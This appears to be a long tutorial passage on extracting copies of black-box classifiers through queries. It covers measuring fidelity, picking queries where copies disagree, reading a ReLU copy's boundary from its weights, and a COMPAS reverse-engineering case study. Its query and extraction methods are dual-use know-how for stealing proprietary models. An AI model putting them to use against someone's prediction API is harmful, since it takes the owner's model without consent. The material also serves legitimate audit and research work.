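Tramèr and colleagues report two rates of disagreement between the copy and the target. *Test error* is the rate on held-out data, and *uniform error* is the rate on points drawn uniformly from the input space. They estimated uniform error from 10,000 such points.

A copy often disagrees with its target more on uniformly random inputs than on test data. One target in "Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs" was a network with 2,225 parameters that predicted race from census records. A copy trained on the probabilities from 1,112 queries agreed with it on 98.2% of test data and 94.3% of uniformly random inputs. With 11,125 queries, both figures were above 99.9%. For several other models, the paper suggests that test points were further from the decision boundary on average, where copies make fewer mistakes.

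A copy can also match the original more often on uniform points than on test data. Using a method designed for decision trees, Tramèr and colleagues copied a spam filter with 100% agreement on uniform points but only 87.2% on test emails. The copy must have missed branches that cover almost none of the input space but contain about an eighth of the test emails. Low error on one kind of input doesn't guarantee low error on the other, so the investigator should report both.

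A copy can also have high overall fidelity while failing across a whole region. If a copy of the XOR target misclassifies only the whole upper corner, its fidelity on uniformly sampled points is 87.5%, but it is right on all the positive points and only half the negative ones. If only 1% of real inputs fall in that corner, its fidelity on data-like points is 99%.

Two accurate models agree on every input that both get right, so high agreement doesn't always come from copying. Jagielski and colleagues copied an image classifier trained on a billion Instagram pictures. A network trained only on the true labels of the public ImageNet photographs matched this target on 95.1% of test images, by a lenient measure that considers the top five classes. Training on the target's answers instead raised this to 96.2%. Stanton and colleagues recommend training another student in the same way from an independent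 teacher, as a control, and measuring how well it agrees with the first teacher. In their experiments, these control students often agreed with the first teacher nearly as well as its own students did.

### Querying where copies disagree

Two copies trained on the same answers can differ because training begins from random weights and processes the data in random order. Jagielski and colleagues measured this effect by repeatedly copying a classifier of clothing pictures. The copies reached 93.4% fidelity on test images and 60.2% on uniformly random images. When the copies used the target's starting weights and data order, fidelity on test images rose only to 93.7%, because graphics processors also introduce small random differences.

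These differences show where more queries are needed. If two copies of a two-class target disagree at a point, one of them must be wrong, so querying the target there always corrects one of them. The investigator can look for such points without querying the target. For example, they can run five copies on 10,000 candidate inputs and query the target only where the copies disagree. Disagreement also limits how high the copies' fidelity can be. If two copies disagree on 6% of inputs, their error rates add up to at least 6%, so at least one has a fidelity of 97% or less.

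Agreement between copies does not guarantee that they are right. If the first 20 queries on the XOR square all miss the upper corner, every copy may wrongly extend the positive class into it. Disagreement sampling would then never query that corner, because the copies agree there. A share of each round's queries should therefore still be random.

The evidence for choosing queries adaptively is mixed. Tramèr and colleagues compared three strategies under label-only access. *Uniform retraining* used random queries, *line-search retraining* looked for points close to the target's boundary by repeated halving, and *adaptive retraining* trained a copy, queried points close to the copy's own boundary and trained again. The results depended on the type of target:

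| Target | Best strategy | Agreement reached | Average queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression with several classes | Adaptive | above 99.9% | 26,000 |
| Support vector machine with a curved boundary | Adaptive | above 99% | 2,050 |
| Network with 20 hidden units | Little difference | 99.2% on test data | 108,200 |

In the third row, which is the closest to the case here, the adaptive strategy gave little benefit over random queries. Tramèr and colleagues had expected that copying a network's boundary might require many points near it. Their strategy used the uncertainty of one copy rather than disagreement among several, so the result doesn't show whether disagreement sampling would do better.

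With very few queries, covering different kinds of input may matter more than finding uncertain ones. *On Stealing Graph Neural Network Models* (2025) compares ways to choose queries for networks that classify items by their links to other items. Choosing a diverse set by clustering gave better accuracy and fidelity on every dataset than choosing the items with the most uncertain predictions. This suggests starting with well-spread points, then querying points where the copies disagree once they have learned the main regions.

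### Why training can fall short

More queries don't always produce a faithful copy, but they did in the easy case that Stanton and colleagues tried first. Their teacher and student were small networks of the same design that classified handwritten digits. The researchers trained the teacher on only 200 images, so it made many mistakes, then trained the student on the teacher's answers to a much larger set. With enough images, the student agreed with the teacher on over 99% of test digits, so it had copied most of the teacher's mistakes too.

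They then repeated the experiment with a much deeper network, ResNet-56, on the CIFAR-100 photographs. The student and teacher agreed on less than 80% of test images, even with 50,000 added synthetic images. The student had the same design as the teacher, so it could have represented the teacher's function exactly. Larger students, other network designs and heavier variation of the training images made little difference.

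The main problem was that training didn't find the solution. A smaller network, ResNet-20, agreed with its teacher on only 79% of its own training images after 300 passes through the data, and on 83% after 5,000 passes. Stanton and colleagues then started students at a weighted average of the teacher's final weights and random ones. When the teacher's weights made up to 25% of the average, training still ended in a poor solution. At 37.5%, agreement rose to nearly 100%. An investigator with only query access can't use this method because it requires the weights they are trying to find.

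The digit experiment is the better guide for small targets, but the photograph experiment shows why a copy that can represent the target's function may still disagree with the target. Good performance on the task doesn't guarantee fidelity either. In language models, *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) finds only a weak and statistically insignificant correlation between students' performance and their agreement with the teacher.

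A failed copy usually shows one of these signs:

| Sign | Likely cause | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| The target gives different answers to the same query | Randomness in the target | Repeat queries and keep the majority |
| The copy is wrong on its own training points | Too few units, too heavy a penalty or a bad random start | More units, a smaller λ or new starts |
| The copy is right on training points but wrong on fresh ones | Too few queries | More queries, especially where copies disagree |
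| Fidelity is high on data-like points but low on uniform ones | Parts of the domain without training points | More uniform queries |
| Fidelity is barely above that of a control | Both models are right on easy inputs | Test where the control and the target disagree |

### When to stop

The investigator should choose the stopping rule before seeing any results. One rule requires no disagreements on 299 fresh points, which shows at 95% confidence that the copy disagrees with the target on less than 1% of inputs. But this test rejects many good copies. A copy that disagrees on 0.2% of inputs has only a 55% chance of passing. Allowing up to four disagreements on 1,000 points supports the same 1% claim, and the same copy then passes 95% of the time.

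If the copy has to pass on both data-like and uniform points, each result has a 5% risk of error, so the confidence that both hold is at least 90%. The stopping rule can also require that copies trained from different random starts agree on, say, 99% of a large set of unqueried points. It should limit the number of queries in case the copies never qualify.

*SoK* (2026), a review of privacy attacks on machine learning, recommends reporting fidelity as a curve against the number of queries. If the curve is still rising when the query budget runs out, more queries would probably help. If it has levelled off below the required fidelity, that suggests a problem with the copy's form, its training or the choice of points. The curve has to be measured on points outside the final test set, or the investigator would be using that set to decide when to stop.

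## Reading the boundary from the copy's weights

Suppose an investigator has trained a copy with two inputs and three hidden units, and the domain is the square in which both inputs lie between −2 and 2. The copy's score is

f(x) = ½ ReLU(2x₁ − 2x₂) + ⅓ ReLU(−3x₁ + 3x₂) + 4 ReLU(0.1x₁ + 0.1x₂ − 5) − 0.5

The raw weights are a poor guide to the rule. The largest outgoing weight, 4, belongs to a unit that outputs zero everywhere on the square. To find the rule, the investigator simplifies the units and then solves for the inputs at which the score is zero:

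1. Rescale the units so that they are comparable.
2. Remove units that never switch on or off within the domain.
3. Merge units that switch at the same line.
4. Draw the line at which each remaining unit switches.
5. Write the linear formula for the score in each region between the lines.
6. Set each formula to zero and keep the part of the solution that lies inside its region.
7. Join the pieces.

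None of this needs further queries to the target.

### Simplifying the units

The rescaling described earlier, which leaves a network's behaviour unchanged, makes the units comparable. For any positive number a,

v ReLU(w·x + b) = av ReLU((w·x + b)/a)

The usual choice for a is the length of w. Every unit's weights then have length 1, the size of b is the distance from the origin to the unit's line, and v shows how steeply the unit raises or lowers the score.

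In the example, it is tidier to divide by 2 for the unit with weights (2, −2) and by 3 for the unit with weights (−3, 3). Both outgoing weights become 1:

f(x) = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁) + 4 ReLU(0.1x₁ + 0.1x₂ − 5) − 0.5

The order of the units is also arbitrary, as *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) shows for a single hidden layer. Someone comparing two copies should therefore rescale both and match similar units instead of pairing units by index.

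The next step is to find the units that never switch. On this square, a unit's input ranges from b − 2(|w₁| + |w₂|) to b + 2(|w₁| + |w₂|). For the unit with bias −5, the range is −5.4 to −4.6. Its input is always negative, so the investigator can delete the unit. If the bias were +5, the input would always be positive, and the unit would add the linear term 4(0.1x₁ + 0.1x₂ + 5) everywhere on the square. The investigator would keep that term but drop the ReLU.

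*AffineLens* (Wei, Qi and colleagues, 2026) uses linear programming to find these units in domains that aren't boxes. Such units can be common. In *SplineCam*, Humayun, Balestriero and colleagues (2023) trained a network with ten units per layer to reproduce an image, and only four units in the last layer switched anywhere in the domain.

Deleting a unit is safe only inside the domain. At (30, 30), far outside the square, the deleted unit has an input of 1 and adds 4 to the full copy's score. The full copy therefore scores 3.5 there, while the shortened copy scores −0.5.

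Merging comes last. If two units have the same weights and bias after rescaling, the investigator replaces them with one unit and adds their outgoing weights. Two units with opposite weights and biases also switch at the same line. Since ReLU(−z) = ReLU(z) − z, they combine into one unit and a linear term:

v₁ ReLU(z) + v₂ ReLU(−z) = (v₁ + v₂) ReLU(z) − v₂z

When both outgoing weights are 1, this is the absolute value |z|. The two remaining units in the example are such a pair, so

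f(x) = |x₁ − x₂| − 0.5

The copy returns the positive class when the two inputs differ by more than 0.5, though a different rule might fit the same recorded answers. To catch algebra mistakes, the investigator can check that the original and simplified scores agree, up to rounding error, at a few thousand random points in the square.

### Regions, pieces and bends

Solving region by region gives the same answer and also works when there is no neat formula. Both units in the example switch at the line x₁ = x₂, which cuts the square into two triangles. Where x₁ is larger, the score is x₁ − x₂ − 0.5, which is zero on the line x₁ − x₂ = 0.5. Where x₂ is larger, the score is x₂ − x₁ − 0.5, which is zero on the line x₂ − x₁ = 0.5. These two parallel lines form the boundary. The band between them is negative, and the rest of the square, about 77% of its area, is positive.

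This boundary has no bends because it never meets the line where the units switch. The copy ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂) − 1 has a boundary that does bend. Its units switch at the two axes, which divide the square into four regions:

| Region | Score | Piece of the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ and x₂ both positive | x₁ + x₂ − 1 | The segment from (1, 0) to (0, 1) |
| Only x₁ positive | x₁ − 1 | The line x₁ = 1, from (1, 0) downwards |
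| Only x₂ positive | x₂ − 1 | The line x₂ = 1, from (0, 1) leftwards |
| Neither positive | −1 | None |

Only the part of each solution that lies inside its region belongs to the boundary. For example, the line x₁ + x₂ = 1 passes through (2, −1), but a different formula applies there and the score is 1.

The joined boundary runs up the line x₁ = 1, turns at (1, 0), runs diagonally to (0, 1) and turns again. Both corners lie on lines where a unit switches, as they do in every such network. Within a region, the score's *gradient*, which lists how fast the score changes with each input, is the sum of vⱼwⱼ over the active units. The gradient is constant there and perpendicular to the boundary, so the boundary is straight. When an input crosses unit j's line to the side where the unit is on, the score gains the term vⱼ(wⱼ·x + bⱼ). This term is zero on the line itself, so the score doesn't jump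 and the pieces on either side meet. But the gradient changes by vⱼwⱼ. At (1, 0), for example, it changes from (1, 0) to (1, 1), a difference of (0, 1), which is the weight vector of the unit that switches on.

The boundary must also bend wherever it crosses the line of a single unit with a nonzero outgoing weight. At such a crossing, the gradient cannot be parallel to wⱼ, so adding a multiple of wⱼ changes the gradient's direction. *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* (2026) credits this observation to Carlini and colleagues, who used it to attack networks that return only labels.

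*Just-In-Time Piecewise-Linear Semantics for ReLU-type Networks* (2025) proves that the boundary is always a finite set of flat pieces. It also gives the distance from an input to the piece in its own region as the size of the score divided by the length of the gradient. This formula is right only if the perpendicular from the input reaches the piece before leaving the region. In the last example, it gives 0.42 for the input (1.5, 0.1), but the nearest boundary point is the corner (1, 0), which is 0.51 away.

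### When the weights are not round numbers

Training rarely produces weights as neat as these. Instead of ReLU(2x₁ − 2x₂), the copy might contain ReLU(2.02x₁ − 1.97x₂ + 0.01). Units that should be opposites then switch at slightly different lines, with thin regions between them. The investigator can still solve for the boundary exactly, or round the weights to get a readable rule.

Rounding changes the unit's input by at most 0.02 × 2 + 0.03 × 2 + 0.01 = 0.11 on the square. A ReLU's output never changes by more than its input does, and the outgoing weight is ½, so the score changes by at most 0.055. Rounding can change the class only where the rounded score is within 0.055 of zero. For this unit, these are the inputs where x₁ − x₂ is between 0.445 and 0.555, which make up 2.4% of the square.

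The rounded rule is a new copy, so the investigator should measure its fidelity to the target separately.

### From straight pieces to a named shape

A ReLU copy's boundary is always made of flat pieces, so if that boundary is a polygon, the target's may be the same polygon or a curve that the copy approximates.

Take a copy with six hidden units whose weight vectors have length 1 and point in directions 60° apart, starting along the x₁ axis. Their biases are zero, their outgoing weights are 1 and the output bias is −2. The units form three opposite pairs, so the score is a sum of absolute values:

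f(x) = |x₁| + |0.5x₁ + 0.866x₂| + |0.5x₁ − 0.866x₂| − 2

The three pairs switch at three lines through the origin, which divide the square into six sectors. In the sector around the positive x₁ axis, the active units have weights (1, 0), (0.5, 0.866) and (0.5, −0.866). These add up to (2, 0), so the score is 2x₁ − 2 and the boundary is x₁ = 1. The other sectors are rotations of this one, so each contributes a side at distance 1 from the origin. The six sides form a regular hexagon that touches the unit circle at the middle of each side and has its corners 1.155 from the origin.

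The copy is positive outside the hexagon. A simpler rule, "positive outside the unit circle", would disagree with the copy on 0.32 of the square's 16 units of area, or about 2%, because the hexagon has an area of 3.46 and the circle has an area of 3.14. An investigator who tested the simpler rule on 100 random points would have about a 13% chance of finding no disagreement.

The rules disagree only in the hexagon's six corners, so the investigator should query the target there. A good set of queries is twelve points at a distance of 1.08 from the origin, spaced 30° apart and starting on the x₁ axis. The circle rule predicts the positive class at all twelve, while the hexagon rule alternates between positive opposite the middle of each side and negative near each corner. For example, the point (0, 1.08) is outside the circle, so the circle rule predicts positive, but its hexagon score is −0.13,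 so the hexagon rule predicts negative. If the target gives consistent answers and follows one of the two rules, querying this one point is enough to tell which. More generally, an investigator who has two rules written out can compute where they disagree without querying the target, then query only there.

A copy trained on a circular target would probably not have sides that just touch the circle. Moving the sides inwards to a distance of 0.96 from the centre reduces the disagreement to 1.4% of the square, and 100 random points then all miss it 23% of the time. The remaining disagreement is at the corners, which stick out of the circle, and along the middle of each side, which now cuts inside it.

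Training wider copies is another way to tell a polygon from a curve. If the target's boundary is a circle, wider copies should keep gaining corners and matching the target more closely. For example, twelve evenly spaced units can produce a twelve-sided polygon that disagrees with the circle on only 0.5% of the square. If the boundary is a hexagon, the six corners should stay where they are as units are added. An investigator who uses the circle to summarize a hexagon should state the 2% error and where it occurs.

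Networks with smooth hidden units, such as sigmoids, can have curved boundaries, so solving region by region does not work for them. One solution is to replace the smooth function with a few straight segments. *How to Explain Neural Networks* (Dong, Liu and colleagues, 2021) did this for a sigmoid network that classified pictures of clothing. The network's accuracy was 88.4% originally, 86.7% with two segments and 88.5% with five, but these figures do not measure fidelity.

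Readers can try these constructions in a browser. TensorFlow's *Tinker With a Neural Network Right Here in Your Browser* lets them train a small network, view each unit's output and edit the weights by hand. A page hosted by Dartmouth also shows each hidden unit's line, although its units use smooth activation functions.

### More inputs, more regions

The algebra is the same with more than two inputs, except that each unit switches at a hyperplane instead of a line. The difficulty is the number of regions. The maximum given earlier for h units and two inputs becomes, with d inputs,

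1 + h + C(h, 2) + … + C(h, d)

where C(h, k) is the number of ways to choose k units from h. If there are at least as many inputs as units, the maximum is 2ʰ, because every combination of on and off can occur.

Wei and colleagues counted the regions of trained networks with one hidden layer, where each input lies between −1 and 1. The last column gives the theoretical maximum for five inputs.

| Hidden units | 2 inputs | 3 inputs | 4 inputs | 5 inputs | Maximum, 5 inputs |
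|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 43 | 318 | 852 | 2,684 | 6,885 |
| 32 | 218 | 1,864 | 10,663 | 62,027 | 242,825 |
| 64 | 742 | 15,800 | 188,312 | 2,149,855 | 8,303,633 |

The trained networks had well under half the maximum number of regions for five inputs, but that helps little when there are two million formulas to read. Adding layers can make the number of regions grow much faster.

Straight lines remain easy to analyse with any number of inputs. A segment crosses each unit's hyperplane at most once, so h units divide it into at most h + 1 parts, and the score is linear on each. The investigator computes the score at every crossing and at both ends. Where two neighbouring scores have opposite signs, linear interpolation gives the exact boundary point between them. In the |x₁ − x₂| copy, the segment from (−1, 0) to (1, 0) crosses the units' line at (0, 0). The scores at the start, crossing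 and end are 0.5, −0.5 and 0.5, so the boundary points are (−0.5, 0) and (0.5, 0). The score is positive at both ends, so checking only the ends would have missed the negative band. *Expressivity Saturation* (2026) extends exact counting along a line to networks with several hidden layers.

### Two-dimensional slices

To draw a picture of a copy with many inputs, the investigator can restrict it to a flat slice. The slice consists of the points p + sq + tr, where p is a chosen input, q and r are two directions, and s and t are the coordinates on the slice. On the slice, a hidden unit with weights w and bias b becomes a unit with inputs s and t, weights w·q and w·r, and bias w·p + b. A one-hidden-layer copy restricted to the slice is therefore still a one-hidden-layer network, and the investigator can read it in the same way.

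A slice can leave out important parts of the rule. Suppose a copy has three inputs and the score

f(x) = |x₁ − x₂| + 5 ReLU(x₃ − 1) − 0.5

On the slice x₃ = 0, the boundary is a pair of parallel lines, and nothing suggests that x₃ matters. But on the slice x₃ = 1.2, the score is at least 0.5 everywhere, so every point is classified as positive. To avoid missing an effect like this, the investigator can use the weights to list the units that switch elsewhere in the domain but not within the slice.

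Humayun and colleagues drew slices of image classifiers, often choosing the slice that passes through three images. Every boundary point on such a slice is a mixture of those three images, so the slice doesn't show how the classifier responds to other kinds of change. A slice may also miss the boundary. When they trained a network to distinguish two breeds of cat, the boundary moved out of one slice between the 100th and 150th pass through the data. However, statistics such as the density of regions varied little between randomly oriented slices. This supports using one slice to estimate how finely the network divides the space around an image, but not to find the shape of the boundary.

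Yousefzadeh and O'Leary (2019), in *Investigating Decision Boundaries of Trained Neural Networks*, found a similar problem with straight lines between images. Their network distinguished ships from planes. Along most of the lines, both images seemed far from the boundary. When the researchers searched in every direction for the nearest boundary point, the distances varied widely. One image was 2.14 from the boundary and another only 0.178. The lines missed this because most of them don't point toward the nearest boundary point.

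### Exact methods for larger copies

Several methods automate the reading procedure. They differ mainly in which regions they examine:

| Method | Regions examined | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| OpenBox, from Chu, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *Exact and Consistent Interpretation for Piecewise Linear Neural Networks* | Those that contain supplied data points | Misses regions without data |
| SplineCam, from Humayun and colleagues | All regions on a two-dimensional slice | Ignores everything off the slice |
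| Edge subdivision, from Berzins (2023), in *Polyhedral Complex Extraction from ReLU Networks using Edge Subdivision* | All regions in a bounded domain | Impractical above eight inputs |
| Boundary propagation, from *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates* (2025) | Those that the boundary passes through | May miss separate parts of the boundary |
| AffineLens, from Wei and colleagues | All regions in a bounded domain | Cost grows steeply with inputs and units |

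OpenBox requires the least computation. For each data point, it records which units are active, the corresponding linear classifier, and the inequalities that define that classifier's region. Chu and colleagues tried it on a network with two inputs and 22 hidden units. The 20,000 training points fell into 266 regions, compared with about 4.2 million conceivable combinations of active units. When a new input falls in an unlisted region, the method adds that region to the list. For a copy, the investigator can supply as many points as they like, but the method may still miss small regions near the boundary.

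Chu and colleagues also found a way to make networks easier to read. They trained two networks to distinguish ankle boots from bags, forcing the weights of one to be non-negative and encouraging most of them to be zero. That network had 3 regions containing data, compared with 78 in the other, and both classified 99.9% of test images correctly. For coats and pullovers, the same constraints reduced the number of regions only from 23 to 18.

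SplineCam finds every region on its slice, including regions that contain no data. It cuts a polygon along the first layer's lines, then works out where the next layer's lines fall inside each resulting region and cuts again. Humayun and colleagues ran it on an untrained network with 8,002 inputs and one hidden layer of 1,000 units, and it found 132,000 regions on a slice in 134 seconds. A 2024 overview, *On the Geometry of Deep Learning*, lists an efficient extension to slices with more than two dimensions as future work.

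Berzins reduces the work by subdividing edges instead of regions. Neighbouring regions share edges, so methods that cut each region separately compute the same corner many times. For each unit, edge subdivision compares the signs of the unit's input at the two ends of every edge and, if they differ, finds the switching point by interpolation. It can process millions of cells in seconds on a consumer graphics card. *TetraSDF* (2025) adapts the technique to extract the zero surface of networks that represent three-dimensional shapes.

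An investigator who wants only the boundary doesn't need every region. Boundary propagation begins in one region that contains part of the boundary, finds the sides through which the boundary leaves, and moves to the regions beyond them. *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates*, which uses this method to check safety guarantees for control systems, proves that it finds the whole boundary if the boundary is connected. The boundary of the |x₁ − x₂| copy is two separate lines, so a search that starts on one would never reach the other. Starting from many boundary points, found along random segments, makes missing part of the boundary less likely but doesn't rule it out.

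AffineLens avoids this problem by visiting every region, including those that the boundary doesn't touch. It moves from each region to its neighbours and uses a linear program to check whether each neighbour exists. Wei and colleagues prove that this reaches every region in a bounded domain, since a path through neighbouring regions connects any two. However, for the network with 64 units and five inputs, checking up to 64 neighbours for each of 2.1 million regions could take around 138 million linear programs.

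Dong and colleagues proposed training a ReLU network to copy a black box from its answers, then finding the copy's boundary with OpenBox. They call this a preliminary scheme because the copy may not be precise enough.

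## Copies that agree on the data but follow different rules

The score |x₁ − x₂| − 0.5, from the last section's main example, classifies the four XOR points correctly. So does the network from the introduction, which is positive when x₁ + x₂ lies between 0.5 and 1.5. An investigator who has only the target's answers on those four points could train either network, read its rule correctly and still report the wrong rule for the target.

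### Two rules for four points

The *difference rule* is positive when |x₁ − x₂| is above 0.5. The *sum rule* is positive when ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − 2ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) − 0.5 is above zero. They agree at the corners of the unit square but not at its centre:

| Input | Difference | Difference rule | Sum | Sum rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | Negative | 0 | Negative |
| (1, 1) | 0 | Negative | 2 | Negative |
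| (1, 0) | 1 | Positive | 1 | Positive |
| (0, 1) | 1 | Positive | 1 | Positive |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0 | Negative | 1 | Positive |

On the unit square, the difference rule is positive in two triangles. One, where x₁ − x₂ is above 0.5, has corners at (0.5, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 0.5). Its two short sides have length 0.5, so its area is 0.125. The other is its mirror image in the corner at (0, 1), and together they cover 25% of the square.

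The sum rule is positive in the band described earlier, where s = x₁ + x₂ is between 0.5 and 1.5. This band covers 75% of the square.

At the corners of the triangle around (1, 0), s is 0.5, 1 and 1.5, so s stays between 0.5 and 1.5 inside the triangle. The same is true of its mirror image. The sum rule is therefore positive wherever the difference rule is, and the two rules disagree on 75% − 25% = 50% of the square. If the target follows one rule and the copy the other, the copy's fidelity is 100% on the four recorded points and 50% on the square.

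The two rules disagree within a tilted square with corners at (0.5, 0), (1, 0.5), (0.5, 1) and (0, 0.5). A single query at its centre, (0.5, 0.5), eliminates the difference rule if the answer is positive and the sum rule if it is negative. Disagreement sampling can find such points automatically, but only if training has produced both kinds of copy.

A negative result at (0.5, 0.5) eliminates one rule but doesn't prove the difference rule. The rule "positive when exactly one input is above 0.5" also fits the four corners and is negative at (0.5, 0.5). A query at (0.8, 0.4) would separate it from the difference rule, because the inputs differ by only 0.4 but exactly one of them is above 0.5.

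Whether the two rules differ depends on which inputs are allowed. If both inputs are yes-or-no answers, the four corners are the only possible inputs, so the two rules describe the same function and there is no fact about which one the target follows. On the larger square used in the last section, with inputs between −2 and 2, the rules disagree on 64% of the area.

### Features that move together

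Correlated features cause the same problem. Suppose the target is positive when x₁ is above 0.5, and x₂ equals x₁ in every record. A linear copy's score depends on w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, which equals (w₁ + w₂)x₁ on these records. The records therefore determine only the sum w₁ + w₂. The rules x₂ > 0.5, 0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ > 0.5 and 2x₁ − x₂ > 0.5 all fit the records perfectly, but x₂ > 0.5 agrees with the target on only half the area of the unit square.

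The split between the weights then depends on how the investigator trained the copy. A penalty on squared weights divides the weight equally between the two features. A penalty on absolute values is the same for every split in which neither weight is negative, so the starting weights or the training algorithm may determine the split. An equal split produced by the squared-weight penalty is therefore not evidence that the target gives both features the same importance.

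Queries that break the correlation distinguish these copies from the target. At (0.7, 0.1), the target returns positive, while the copy that uses x₂ and the copy that averages the features both return negative. At (0.6, 0.9), the target returns positive, but the copy with weights 2 and −1 returns negative.

Real features are rarely identical, but a strong correlation between two of them is enough to hide that a copy uses the wrong one. If two features follow a joint normal distribution with correlation ρ, and each rule splits its own feature at the mean, the rules disagree on a fraction arccos(ρ)/π of cases. This is 14% for a correlation of 0.9 and 4.5% for 0.99. At a correlation of 0.99, a copy that uses entirely the wrong feature could therefore have 95.5% fidelity on points that resemble the data.

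A copy can also use a recorded feature to make up for one that is missing from the records. Suppose the target's score falls by 0.05 for each year of age and rises by 1 for each point on a survey question that the investigator can't see. If points on that question fall by an average of 0.02 per year of age, a linear copy that has only age will learn a slope of −0.07. This slope gives the best predictions available without the survey answers, but it misstates how the target uses age.

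### Copying COMPAS from public records

COMPAS is a score that US courts use in bail and parole decisions to estimate the risk that a defendant will offend again. Its developer, Northpointe, which now trades as equivant, keeps the formula secret. The news organisation ProPublica used a public records request to obtain the scores of people assessed in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014, and other researchers have since used the data. Missing and correlated features complicate the study of COMPAS, and these researchers could not submit invented defendants to see their scores.

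ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* tested whether the score was biased against certain groups. ProPublica fitted a regression that predicted a medium or high score from race, sex, age group, prior offences and a few other features. The coefficient for Black defendants was 0.477, so their odds of such a score were about 1.6 times those of white defendants with the same recorded features. Northpointe's *Response to ProPublica* rejected the conclusion of racial bias and criticised the regression models as misspecified.

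Tan, Caruana and colleagues (2017), in *Distill-and-Compare*, trained a readable copy on the same data. Its score is a sum of curves, one for each feature, with optional terms for pairs of features, so a reader can plot what each feature contributes. They also trained a model of the same form to predict whether people actually reoffended, and compared the two models' curves.

The method was validated on two scores whose inputs were known. The first estimates the risk that a person stopped by New York police has a weapon, adding 3 points for one circumstance and 1 point for each of two others. From 126,457 records with 40 features, the copy recovered these weights and gave the other features zero. The second is a Chicago Police score for the risk of involvement in a shooting. The police say it uses eight of the 16 features in the data, and the copy gave no importance to the other eight.

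The COMPAS copy was much less faithful. Its root-mean-square error was 2.0 points on a scale from 1 to 10. A linear model had an error of 2.1 and a random forest 2.0, so more flexible models barely helped. Adding 3,000 people to the training set lowered the error only to 1.98, and training on 1,000 people raised it only to 2.1.

Tan and colleagues therefore suspected that the records lacked important features. If a missing feature affects the score and also predicts reoffending, the copy and the reoffending model should tend to make large errors on the same people. For COMPAS, the 95% interval for the correlation between the two models' errors was 0.10 to 0.13, which is weak but clearly above zero. For the other three scores they studied, the intervals lay between 0 and 0.03. The successes on the New York and Chicago scores are therefore weak evidence about the COMPAS copy, because those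 records contained the features that the targets used.

One of the copy's curves showed a low risk for defendants aged 18 and 19, although the youngest defendants were the most likely to reoffend. Tan and colleagues suggested several possible reasons, including how few people that young were in the data. People aged 18 to 20 made up 3% of the sample.

### Isolating the effect of age

Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020) argue in *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction* that such copies can be wrong about age because age may be correlated with the missing survey answers. They tried to isolate the effect of age instead of copying the whole score. Of the 18,610 people in their data, they used the 11,757 assessed before trial.

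Northpointe's guide for practitioners gives the score for violent reoffending as a weighted sum of age, age at first arrest, and three subscales: history of violence, history of noncompliance, and vocation and education. Before Northpointe converts it to a scale of 1 to 10, this sum is the *raw score*. Only the two age variables can lower it. Rudin and colleagues reasoned as follows:

1. At any given age, the lowest raw score should belong to people with zero on every subscale whose first arrest is the current one.
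2. In a plot of raw score against age, these people form the lower edge of the cloud of points.
3. If the score is a sum of separate terms, the lower edge shows the effect of age without the subscales, even if the subscales are correlated with age.
4. If the published formula is right, the edge is a straight line.

The edge was curved. Rudin and colleagues removed fewer than ten people per score whose recorded ages seemed wrong, then fitted connected straight segments to about 100 people near the edge:

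| Score | Ages | Change in raw score per year |
|---|---|---|
| General reoffending | Up to 33 | −0.056 |
| General reoffending | 33 to 50 | −0.033 |
| General reoffending | Over 50 | −0.021 |
| Violent reoffending | Up to 22 | −0.205 |
| Violent reoffending | 22 to 35 | −0.070 |
| Violent reoffending | 35 to 48 | −0.040 |
| Violent reoffending | Over 48 | −0.026 |

An extra year of age lowers the violent score about eight times as much at 20 as at 50. Age also contributes most to the scores of the youngest defendants, which contradicts the copy by Tan and colleagues, where ages 18 and 19 had low risk.

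The result depends on there being people at most ages who score zero on every subscale. Rudin and colleagues couldn't check this fully, because the public data contain none of the 22 questions on work, education and substance abuse. As indirect support, they note that at many ages several people on the edge had exactly the same score, which would be an odd coincidence if their survey answers affected it. The curve also stayed almost the same when they used at most 150 people of each age, so it doesn't seem to result from the larger number of young defendants. But for nearly everyone on the edge, current age equals age at first arrest, so the edge gives the combined effect of the two variables and can't be used to tell which of them causes the bend.

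The curve casts doubt on ProPublica's regression, which used only three age groups: under 25, 25 to 45 and over 45. The raw score for general reoffending falls by almost 0.9 between 25 and 45 on the curve, but the regression does not account for this difference. Black defendants in the data were younger, with a median age of 27 compared with 33 for white defendants, so the regression could have attributed to race an effect of age within each group.

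To test whether COMPAS depends on race, Rudin and colleagues subtracted the age curve from each score and used criminal history, with and without race, to predict the remainder. For general reoffending, adding race lowered their best method's error from 0.521 to 0.506, and three other methods also improved only slightly. The researchers hypothesise that COMPAS depends at most weakly on race after accounting for age and criminal history.

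However, a small improvement in error can hide a noticeable difference between groups. If two groups of equal size differed by 0.25 raw points for reasons that the other features don't capture, adding race would reduce an error of 0.521 to 0.506, the same improvement as in the experiment. For a defendant under 33, a difference of 0.25 is equivalent to being about four and a half years younger. The difference could come from race or from missing survey answers that are correlated with race, and the records don't show which.

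An investigator can report how much the answer varies among all good copies instead of choosing one. Rudin and colleagues mention an analysis by Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2019), which searched among models that closely approximate COMPAS to find those that depend most and least on race.

### The developer's reply

Two Northpointe employees, Eugenie Jackson and Christina Mendoza, replied to the paper. *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring* (Rudin, Wang and Coker, 2020) quotes them as calling the published equation a "clearly informal description" and saying that variable transformations were beyond the guide's scope. Rudin and colleagues reasonably take this as a sign that the company may transform age nonlinearly, as they had inferred. But the quotation doesn't give the transformation, so it can't confirm the numbers in the table.

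Jackson and Mendoza also objected that COMPAS counts arrests, while Rudin and colleagues had counted charges. When Rudin's group repeated part of the analysis with arrests, they found a somewhat clearer lower edge for criminal history. This weakens their original finding that the score depends surprisingly little on criminal history, because poor data could explain part of that result.

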